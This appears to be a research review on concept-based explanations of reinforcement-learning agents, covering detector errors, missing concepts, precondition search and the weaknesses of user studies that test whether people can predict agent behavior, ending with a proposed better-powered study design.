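Suppose a user has learned from explanations that the agent in Montezuma's Revenge jumps when a skull is on its left and otherwise walks. Such an explanation can fail if a detector detects a concept incorrectly, the vocabulary lacks the concept that matters, or the explanation names a concept the agent didn't use. The effect of a detection error depends on whether the agent also relies on the detector, so the table has two rows for it.

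| Fault | Example | User's forecast | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread concept that the agent relies on | The detector overlooks a skull | Jump (from the screen) or walk (from the explanation) | Walk |
| Misread concept that appears only in the explanation | The detector overlooks a skull | Walk (from the explanation) | Jump |
| Missing concept | The agent jumps only over moving skulls, but the vocabulary has no word for movement | Jump over a still skull | Walk |
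| Concept the agent didn't use | The agent jumps at ledges, but the explanation names the skull | Walk at a ledge with no skull | Jump |

In the first row, the explanation misdescribes the room but accurately describes the agent, as CW-Net's did at the traffic cone. *LICORICE* (2024) reports that random errors in concept values significantly reduced the rewards of agents that choose their actions from concepts. A user who saw the wrong values would be more likely to predict the resulting bad moves than one who saw only the screen.

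A detector's average accuracy doesn't measure how much harm its errors do. Raman and colleagues prove that even if every detector is right almost everywhere, errors in one state can give that state the same description as another where the agent's prospects are completely different.

If an explanation leaves out a concept that the agent uses, users will make the same prediction in situations where the agent acts differently, and the agent may seem inconsistent. The error is harder to notice when an explanation names a concept that the agent doesn't use. Suppose an agent jumps because of ledges, and a skull and a ledge appear together in eight of ten test situations, while each of the other two has only one of them. Someone who wrongly believes that the agent jumps because of skulls will still predict 80% of its actions correctly. They might do better than someone with no explanation, so a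 test has to include enough situations where only the named concept or only the real cause is present.

### Searching for a missing condition

When an action in a user's alternative plan fails, Sreedharan and colleagues' method looks for a missing precondition, something that must be true for the action to work. It starts with the concepts absent at the failure and rules out any that are also absent in nearby states where the action works. It finds those states by making random moves from states in the agent's plan or the user's alternative, and stops after a fixed number of samples.

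In this invented example, moving left fails because a skull is in the way:

| State | Absent concepts | Concepts still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Moving left fails on the floor, next to a skull | No skull on the left, holding the key, on an upper platform | All three |
| Moving left works on an upper platform | Holding the key | No skull on the left, on an upper platform |
| Moving left works on the floor, with the skull on the right | Holding the key, on an upper platform | No skull on the left |

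Without a concept for skulls, the list would have been empty after the second success. A true precondition must be present whenever the action works, so an empty list means no single concept in the vocabulary explains the failure.

But a non-empty list doesn't prove that the vocabulary is sufficient. If the vocabulary had lacked a concept for skulls and the search had stopped after the first success, it would have returned "on an upper platform" as the missing condition. The user would then expect moving left to fail anywhere on the floor, even with no skull nearby.

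The list can also become empty even when the vocabulary has the right concepts. If a door opens for an agent that has either a key or a password, neither concept is present in every success, so the search removes both. Sreedharan and colleagues handle such cases by adding compound concepts, such as "has a key or a password".

Detector errors can have the same effect. If a detector misses a true precondition 1% of the time, the precondition has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying on the list after 100 successes. The Montezuma detectors were 99.72% accurate on average, but the researchers found that misses could still remove the correct concept and empty the list.

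When a concept really is missing, they suggest asking the user for more concepts, perhaps with a saliency map to show where to look. The map can highlight things nobody has named. The search can then test each suggestion, which would check how people interpret the map.

### Why a correct explanation scored only 0.51

To allow for detector errors, Sreedharan and colleagues estimate the probability that each concept is a precondition. Let q be the current probability and p the share of all states in which the concept is present. If the action works in a state where the concept is present, the new probability, assuming a perfect detector, is

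q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q))

A real precondition is present in every success, while an irrelevant concept is present by coincidence with probability p. Suppose q starts at 0.5. For a concept present in 90% of states, one success raises it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53, because the concept would probably have been there anyway. The table shows how the evidence accumulates:

| Share of states with the concept | After 1 success | After 10 successes | After 100 successes |
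|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.74 | Above 0.99 |
| 99.95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

One correct explanation in Montezuma's Revenge reached a probability of only 0.511. The researchers attribute this to how common its concept was. For the probability to be that low after about 100 samples, the concept must have been present in nearly every state; 90% would not have been enough. Negative concepts can be this common. The game's rarest concept appeared in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negative was true in 99.95%.

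The search still chose the right concept because it had eliminated all the others. The probability of 0.511 reflects only the evidence for this concept, not the elimination of the rest, so a system that showed only explanations with a probability above 0.9 would have withheld a correct one. In Sokoban, by contrast, the correct explanations averaged above 0.99.

If a detector reports that a concept is absent from a success, the probability that success requires the concept falls, but not to zero. Suppose a concept is present in 90% of states, and the detector misses it 1% of the time but never reports it falsely. One report of absence then lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.08, and it takes about 23 successes with the concept detected to bring it back to 0.5. The search removes a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01, so this one report would not remove it.

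Even a probability of 0.99 applies only to the rule of the task, not to whether the agent follows it. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that users could place undeserved trust in an agent that doesn't follow the rule.

### Selecting concepts that matter for decisions

Raman and colleagues address incomplete vocabularies by choosing the concepts an agent needs to make good decisions. They illustrate the problem with four numbered states in a loop. At each step, the agent can stay or move to a neighboring state. It earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4.

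With only the concept "even number", the agent can act perfectly by staying in odd states and moving out of even ones. It then earns an average of 9.5 points if each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before. With only the concept "divisible by three", the agent can distinguish only state 3, so it has to act the same way in the other three states and earns 9.1. The loss is small, but someone who has only this concept can't tell state 1, where the best agent stays, from state 2, where it moves.

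For larger tasks, their 2026 algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, measures the difference between two states as

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The algorithm searches for a fixed number of concepts that minimize the total difference between states with identical descriptions, where the difference between two states is the largest gap in the value of any action. The concepts are also meant to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states that call for different actions.

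With perfect detectors, agents earned more reward in four of five tasks when the algorithm selected their concepts than when any of three simpler methods did. In MiniGrid, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, the algorithm usually chose three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, while two of the simpler methods chose none of them. A person describing the room might also think of the key and the door before the agent's direction.

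Agents perform poorly when their concept detectors are inaccurate, even if the concepts themselves are well chosen. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with only two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, and agents whose detectors were 85% accurate scored at most 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accurate detectors scored 77.

Raman and colleagues tested the effect of correcting wrong concept values, but they used a program to make the corrections and did no human evaluation. Correcting half the concepts in CartPole raised the agent's reward by 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%. These results show that the concepts are useful to an agent, but they don't show that people can use them to predict an agent's behavior.

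In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants recognized 8, 16 or 32 concepts in an image and then predicted a classifier's output. The same task, with participants predicting an agent's next action instead, could show whether people predict better with decision-relevant concepts and how many concepts they can keep track of.

The algorithm also can't select a concept that is missing from its list of candidates. For the Breakout agent that copied its moves from hint pixels, the algorithm could have identified the pixels as relevant only if someone had thought to list them.

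### Checking whether the agent used a concept

Researchers can test whether an agent used a concept by changing its value and seeing whether the action changes. This is easiest when the agent chooses its actions from concept values. In *LICORICE*, changing only the value for whether a door was open changed the agent's action.

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for concepts in agents that had no concept layer. They matched single neurons with logical combinations of concepts. In an agent that plays blackjack, one neuron was active mostly when the player's cards added up to between 17 and 21. When they changed the total from 20 to 14, the neuron became inactive and the agent took another card instead of stopping.

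This confirms that the agent responds to the total. But changing the total could also affect the rest of the network, so the test doesn't show that this neuron caused the response. Switching off only this neuron would test that more directly.

### Wrong explanations of a simulated car

The closest experiment with wrong explanations of an agent measured people's opinions. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine traffic situations three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation each time. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, using ordinary concepts such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road".

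| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction with explanation (0 to 10) | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian) | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Every difference between rows is statistically significant. The wrong explanations didn't persuade participants here, but their errors were easy to notice. Participants could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian, and they also saw the same scene with a correct explanation. Viewers would have no such clue if an explanation named a plausible cause that the agent didn't use.

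Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the car's driving even though the driving was always the same. Losing confidence is reasonable if the car really mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, since that mistake could matter at the next crossing, but less so if only the explanation was wrong. Participants could not tell which had happened, and nobody asked them to predict what the car would do.

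In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people worked with a robot that checked locations for danger. In some versions, the robot's camera was faulty, so it missed threats that it could only detect by sight. Some of its explanations reported what its sensors had found, so they could describe the sensor readings accurately but still be wrong about whether the location was safe. Both the robot's ability and the type of explanation affected how often people made correct decisions. But the study measured how well people used the robot's advice, not whether they could predict it.

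### Can an unfaithful explanation be convincing and harmful?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, argues that when an explanation is convincing, people may not notice that it doesn't describe what influenced the model. For agents, the strong version of this argument is that an unfaithful explanation raises people's ratings but makes their predictions worse than having no explanation. No study of agents has tested both effects together, and the evidence from other systems is mixed.

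Misleading explanations can increase people's trust in an AI system. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. The participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a system when it came with a misleading explanation, even though its decisions were equally wrong with or without the explanation. But people can trust a system without being able to predict what it will do.

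Other evidence from classifiers shows that bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), unfaithful explanations lowered trust in a moderately accurate classifier, and people distrusted a bad classifier whatever explanation they saw. For a highly accurate classifier, people reported similar trust with faithful and random explanations, but they followed its recommendations more often with faithful ones.

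Explanations can also be empty. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations of chess puzzles with ones that contained no useful information. People were about equally satisfied with both, but those who received the useful explanations solved the puzzles significantly better. The empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes an experiment with a language model's answers in which people performed best with explanations they found less helpful, and those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse. The explanations always supported the model's answer, even when it was wrong, so people who found them convincing may have checked the answers less carefully. Less careful checking is a danger for anyone deciding whether to accept an answer, but the participants weren't predicting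 what the model would say.

The best evidence on prediction comes from the experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which people predicted a simulated classifier's labels from highlights of varying accuracy. As the highlights' overlap with the part of the curve that determined the label fell from 100% to 70%, participants' average advantage over guessing fell by more than three-quarters. The share who felt they understood the AI fell by only a third, from 59% to 40%.

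Small errors may do less damage. Average accuracy was 62.5% with 85% overlap and 69% with correct highlights, a difference that could be due to chance. But nobody who saw highlights with only 70% or 55% overlap predicted more than 15 of the 20 labels correctly.

These results support a weaker version of the argument, in which people's ratings fall as explanations get worse, but more slowly than their accuracy does. Every participant saw some kind of highlight, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

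## How much do weak study designs limit the findings?

Weak designs severely limit the findings, because most of the experiments fall short of a fair test of prediction in several ways. A larger sample would make an estimate more precise, but it wouldn't correct a study that gave one group more information or let participants read the answer from the screen.

### The studies side by side

The first eight rows of the table cover experiments with concept explanations, and the rest cover other kinds.

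| Study | Outcome measured | Comparison | People per condition | Agents | Explanation visible at test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First StarCraft experiment | Agent's next action | Clips only | 30 | 1 | No |
| StarCraft follow-up | Agent's next action, or one's own | Clips only | 30 | 1 per scenario | No |
| *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* | Agent's route, up or down | Agent's choice only, heatmap, action values | 19–21 | 1 | No |
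| Verma and colleagues | Sequence that can reach a given state | Descriptions of keys | 41–43 | 1 | Partly, in the answer options |
| Das and colleagues | Own game score | No information, actions, action values | 15 | 1 per game | No |
| Sreedharan and colleagues | Own time and steps | Saliency map | 23–25 | 1, for the saliency map only | After failed pushes |
| CW-Net ratings, 2024 | Agreement with a mistaken belief | Generic explanation | 60 | 1 | Read just before |
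| CW-Net predictions, as reported by The Rundown | Car's behavior | Speed and steering | 99 in all | 1 | Not reported |
| Vamshi and Yang | Whether the car will drive safely | Text without an explanation | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | Cause of a known failure | Video and snapshots | 33–37 | 4 scenarios | Yes |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Agent's next action | Older counterfactual method | 58–63 | 2 | No |
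| Iyer and colleagues | Pacman's direction | Screenshots | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Anderson and colleagues | Agent's next target | No explanation | About 31 | 1 | No |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | Reward the agent prefers | Policy summary | About 29 | Several | Yes |
| Towers and colleagues | Agent's goal | Three other explanations | 100, the same people | 4 | Yes |
| Paleja and colleagues | Model's output | Neural network | 34, the same people | 3 models | Yes |

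In five of the 16 experiments, participants predicted what the agent would do next with no explanation of that decision on the screen. Three of those five tested concept explanations: the two with StarCraft and the one with colored shapes.

### Predicting the agent by imagining oneself

People who know nothing about an agent can still predict its behavior by asking what they would do in its place. Iyer and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions may happen to match ours because of how a game rewards play, and that only its more unusual decisions show how its decision-making differs from ours.

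If a sensible person would make the same choice as the agent in eight of ten test states, they can score 80% without knowing anything about the agent. Even a perfect explanation could then add only 20 percentage points, and one that corrected a single answer would add 10.

The total score can also hide what people have learned:

| Participant | Eight ordinary states | Two surprising states | Score |
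|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the agent to act as they would | 8 correct | 0 correct | 80% |
| Knows the agent's quirk but expects it too often | 6 correct | 2 correct | 80% |

Towers and colleagues gave one Ms. Pacman agent the goal of losing a life, partly to see whether people recognize behavior that makes no sense to them. After watching a video, people identified this goal in 45 of 100 answers, but they chose eating energy pills and ghosts in 28 and surviving in 21. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly. Their counts only partly support this, because when people were shown the sentence naming the next action, they chose "lose a life" 86 times out of 400 but chose "eat energy pills and ghosts", a sensible goal, even less often.

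The agents also sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly. A participant who identified an agent's goal and assumed the agent was competent would have mispredicted those moves.

Researchers can control for this by asking a separate group what they would do in each candidate state. They can then choose equal numbers of states where the group's most common answer matches the agent's action and states where it doesn't, and report prediction accuracy separately for each set. They should choose the states before the main experiment so that they can't favor ones where their explanation worked.

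A test with equal numbers of surprising and ordinary states overstates how often an explanation will matter in use. Suppose surprising states make up 5% of an agent's work, and an explanation raises prediction accuracy only in those states, from 10% to 60%. The overall gain is 25 points in the test but 2.5 points in everyday use, although the surprising states may be where accidents happen.

### Explanations that contain the answer

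Whether an explanation gives away the answer depends on the task. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking users to predict the agent's next action or goal, and also asking which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. The last question is a poor test of counterfactual explanations because they usually show such a change.

One proposed way to keep explanations from giving away the answer is to ask people to predict the agent's next sub-goal, since an explanation can state the next action or the final goal without stating the step in between. But some explanations state that step too. In the StarCraft follow-up, for example, people were told that the agent was training marines so that it could attack, which would answer a question about its next sub-goal.

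Leaving explanations on the screen makes it easier to copy from them. Amitai and colleagues let participants look back at the explanations while answering. In *GANterfactual-RL*, participants comparing two agents could again see the earlier situations and explanations, along with their own notes.

Researchers can check how much an explanation gives away by showing it to a separate group, hiding the situation, and asking them to predict the agent's action. If people choose the right action out of five 70% of the time, the explanation contains most of the answer.

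Withdrawing the explanation and testing people in new states removes most of the problem. The new states have to differ in ways that stop people from answering correctly just by remembering that the agent jumped in a particular room. One solution is to show some combinations of concepts only in the test. People might learn about skulls on the floor and keys on platforms, then predict what the agent will do when a skull is on a platform.

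### Playing well, agreeing and preferring

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) measured participants' opinions of explanations rather than their ability to predict the agent's behavior. Participants saw saliency maps for three games, including the racing game Enduro, and answered yes or no to whether each explanation was reasonable and matched their own understanding. A "yes" means that the agent seems to look where the participant would, which doesn't show that the participant knows what it will do.

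Vamshi and Yang also asked participants to rate how well each prototype represented its action. Participants rated the automatically selected and human-chosen examples about equally for acceleration, and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings are useful for choosing pictures, but they don't test whether people can predict what the agent will do.

Playing well is a more tempting substitute for predicting the agent well, because researchers can score it objectively. Suppose an agent plays the best move in 90% of positions, and a learner predicts its move by picking the one they think is best. If lessons raise the learner's share of best moves from 50% to 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, both will choose the best move in 63% of positions, up from 45%. The learner now predicts the agent much better without having learned anything about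 it. But they are less likely to predict its move correctly in the 10% of positions where it errs.

Gyevnar and Towers include task performance among their measures for teams of people and agents because it is often what matters for such teams, but they warn that a team can do well without any explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues also say clearly that their Sokoban test measured understanding of the task. It is a mistake to cite such results as evidence of how well people predict an agent.

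Small differences in wording can also limit the findings. Verma and colleagues write that they asked which sequence the agent *should* execute, but the survey asked which sequence Link *can* take, and neither question is about what the agent *will* do.

Most of these studies could have added a prediction test with little extra work. For example, after the last game of Connect 4, Das and colleagues could have shown participants ten new positions, including some where the expert plays badly, and asked them to predict the expert's move.

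### Comparing words with nothing

Comparing people who see an explanation such as "a pedestrian is crossing" with people who see none doesn't show whether putting the information in words helps. The first group may predict better because of the fact itself, which a picture or a number might have conveyed equally well.

Better comparisons are often hard to build. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no other method that could explain a failed action without extra knowledge of the task, so they used saliency maps as the comparison, since these could at least highlight the right area. Das and colleagues decided against comparing their explanations with ones based on missing conditions, which they say require a hierarchical task, or with causal explanations, which require a causal model.

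Groups being compared need the same practice as well as explanations in the same format. Verma and colleagues described both capabilities and keys in the form "if these conditions hold, this happens", but people in the capability group matched six descriptions to a list of eight phrases, while people in the key group matched five descriptions to a list of five. The survey used each person's chosen phrases in later questions, so someone who had mistaken "pick up the key" for "break the key" would have had to plan with the wrong phrase.

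The right comparison depends on the question. A company choosing between two finished displays should test them as they are, even if one contains more information. A researcher who wants to know whether people learn better from words should first list the facts that every display must convey, such as which object mattered and which way it pushed the decision. The researcher should then check that readers with plenty of time can recover those facts about equally often from each display.

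Researchers can add a color or symbol to the saliency map to show whether an object attracts or repels the agent. If the improved map works as well as the sentence, the ordinary map did worse because it lacked that information, not because it was a picture.

### One agent and a few scenes

A study with one agent can precisely measure an explanation's effect on people's predictions of that agent, but it provides little evidence about other agents. Suppose the benefit of an explanation varies from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even with unlimited participants, a study of one agent can estimate the average benefit across agents only to within about 10 points. The margin is about 5 points with 4 agents and about 2.5 with 16.

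The agents may also be unusually orderly. Verma and colleagues tested their method on agents that followed hand-written rules or a standard search algorithm. An agent trained with reinforcement learning may behave less regularly, and its capabilities may be harder for people to summarize.

Researchers tend to choose tasks that people already understand. Vamshi and Yang measured their agents' performance in six environments but ran the user study in only one, car racing. In four of the others, the agent receives a list of physical measurements instead of a picture. The fifth was Pong, and they chose car racing over it because non-experts naturally understand driving. Participants could therefore use their own driving experience to guess what the car would do.

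Choosing scenes by hand is a further problem. The CW-Net study used three events where the explanations had already proved helpful. Towers and colleagues did better by generating an explanation of every agent's decision in 20 game situations, five from each goal. Five people answered each of the 80 combinations of situation and agent for each type of explanation, so no single scene could dominate the result.

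Gyevnar and Towers accept simple grid worlds as a first step but want tests in environments closer to real use. They also want standard benchmarks, because two studies with different tasks can't be compared even if both measure prediction objectively.

### How small an effect can a study detect?

A study's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. For two groups of n people, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

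d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. The table includes a small correction for sample size. The last column assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| People per group | Smallest detectable effect (d) | In percentage points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.06 | 21 | Connect 4 and Lunar Lander |
| 20 | 0.91 | 18 | Colored shapes |
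| 25 | 0.81 | 16 | Car-racing prototypes |
| 30 | 0.74 | 15 | StarCraft |
| 60 | 0.52 | 10 | CW-Net ratings |

A study with 15 people per group can reliably detect only very large effects. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, such a study would find a significant difference only about one time in four. The observed difference must be at least 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by half or more. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will make explanations look better than they are.

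Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 64 people per group, and detecting 0.3 takes about 175, so a nonsignificant result from a small study is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work. Amitai and colleagues justify their sample size by noting that it matches earlier user studies in the field, but if those studies were too small, theirs is too.

A study needs far fewer people if everyone sees every explanation, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a study can detect an effect of 0.5 with about 34 people in total, compared with 128 in separate groups. However, Amitai and colleagues note that people may learn from one condition and do better in the next. Researchers who use the same people throughout need a different agent for each explanation, because people will remember what they learned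 about the previous agent.

### Repeated answers and repeated tests

Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. Someone who misunderstands the instructions may get all ten wrong. If each person gives m answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the total is worth about

total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Paleja and colleagues collected six answers per person for each model, three accelerations and three lane changes, which makes 204 answers from 34 people. Both answers to a question depend on following the same tree correctly, so the correlation could be high. At ρ = 0.5, the 204 answers would be worth only about 58.

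If they repeated their study, Towers and colleagues would ask more questions: five or six for each of four explanations, or ten to twelve for each of three. This would help only up to a point. At ρ = 0.2, going from 4 to 12 questions reduces the variance of a group's average by a third, while tripling the number of people reduces it by two-thirds. They would also add attention checks throughout the survey to catch people who rush, which extra questions alone wouldn't do.

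In analyzing response times, the researchers treated 400 answers from 100 people as independent. They found that people shown the sentence naming the next action took longer over correct answers than over wrong ones (p = 0.029), and they suggest that people were working out how the action could serve each goal. But because each person's answers were counted separately, a few slow, careful people could have produced much of the difference.

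It was also one of four such tests, one for each explanation. If none of the explanations had a real relationship with time, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 here, and the p-value of 0.029 is above that.

Another analysis in the same study avoids both problems. Towers and colleagues compared each person's total time with their overall accuracy, which gives one pair of numbers per person, and found a correlation of 0.325. They call it weak and say that slower people weren't significantly more accurate, but with 100 people the correlation is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.001). People who took longer tended to be more accurate, though time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

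Verma and colleagues tested response time on each of five questions, and all five results were significant, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same people answered all five questions, so the results are closer to one finding measured five times than to five separate findings.

Questionnaires quickly increase the number of statistical tests. The survey in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* covered seven qualities, including usefulness, precision and trust. Its four groups form six pairs, so there are 42 possible comparisons, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* lists four hypotheses for its coffee experiment, about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. The result for trust (p ≈ 0.034) would not be significant after correcting for all four.

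Das and colleagues handled multiple comparisons well by using Tukey's test, which adjusts for comparing every pair of groups. Their Lunar Lander study had 21 pairs. Researchers can also specify one main outcome and a few comparisons in advance and treat everything else as exploratory.

### A study that avoids these faults

Gyevnar and Towers describe mini-world, a small grid environment that would suit a better study. It has trees, rocks and water, and in it farmers grow crops, skeletons attack everyone and soldiers protect the farmers. The agent controls one soldier, which can move in four directions or attack, so a random guess at its next action would be right 20% of the time. In the design that follows, the soldier's reward has three named parts: protecting farmers, killing skeletons and staying alive.

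The researchers train 16 soldiers. Eight are sound, four can't detect skeletons next to water, and four get no reward for protecting farmers. The researchers run a pilot study to check that people can't easily spot the flaws from a short video. Each participant studies two soldiers, each chosen to be sound or flawed by a separate coin flip, so participants can't use what they know about one to guess whether the other is flawed.

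Participants see one of four displays. To make them, a program removes one object at a time from a scene and records how this changes the value of each action, separately for each part of the reward. All three explanations come from this record. When a soldier moves north, they might look like this:

| Condition | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Concepts | "The soldier moves north instead of attacking because a skeleton is near a farmer. This protects the farmer." |
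| Saliency map | The skeleton and farmer highlighted in the color for "protecting farmers", with symbols showing that they favor north over attacking |
| Reward decomposition | Bars for moving north and attacking, with pictures of the skeleton and farmer beside the "protecting farmers" bars |
| No explanation | The scene and the move |

Each explanation shows which objects mattered, which alternative the soldier rejected and what it stood to gain. None of them describes the flaw, so a participant can discover it only by noticing, for example, that skeletons next to water never appear among the reasons. Before the main study, the researchers revise the displays until readers can find the same facts in each one about equally often.

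Participants spend the same amount of time on 20 scenes with explanations for each soldier. The researchers then show them 20 new scenes without explanations. In ten of these, the soldier does what most people in a separate group said they would do, and in the other ten it doesn't. Each set of ten has equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar layouts. Overall, the soldier succeeds in half of the familiar layouts and half of the unfamiliar ones, so participants gain no advantage by assuming it will fail in unfamiliar layouts.

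For each scene, participants choose the soldier's next action and give the probability that it will succeed. After the last scene, they say whether the soldier has a defect and, if so, what it is. The main outcome is accuracy in the surprising scenes, based on 20 answers per person. The researchers plan to compare the concept condition with each of the three other conditions, so they divide the 5% significance threshold by three.

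The sample size follows from a few assumptions, which a pilot study should check:

1. The smallest gain worth detecting is 10 percentage points, or two more correct answers out of 20.
2. If average accuracy is about 50% and ρ is 0.15, individual scores have a standard deviation of √(0.25 × (0.15 + 0.85/20)) ≈ 0.22, or 22 points.
3. For 80% power at the stricter threshold, the gain must be 3.24 times its standard error, so the standard error can be at most 3.09 points. Squared, this is about 9.5.
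4. If the benefit varies between soldiers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of 16 soldiers accounts for 5²/16 ≈ 1.6 of that total.
5. Variation between people can then account for the remaining 8. Solving 2 × 22²/n = 8 gives about 120 people per condition.

The study needs 134 people per condition, or 536 in all, which allows for 10% of participants failing attention checks. The analysis should use a statistical model that accounts for differences between people, soldiers and scenes instead of treating every answer as independent.

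This is much larger than the existing studies but still affordable. Towers and colleagues paid £5 for a survey with a median time of about 14 minutes. At that rate, a 45-minute session would cost about £16 per person and £8,500 in total, before the recruitment site's fees. A team with less money could compare only concepts and saliency maps. That single planned comparison could use the ordinary 5% threshold and would need about 86 people per condition before exclusions.
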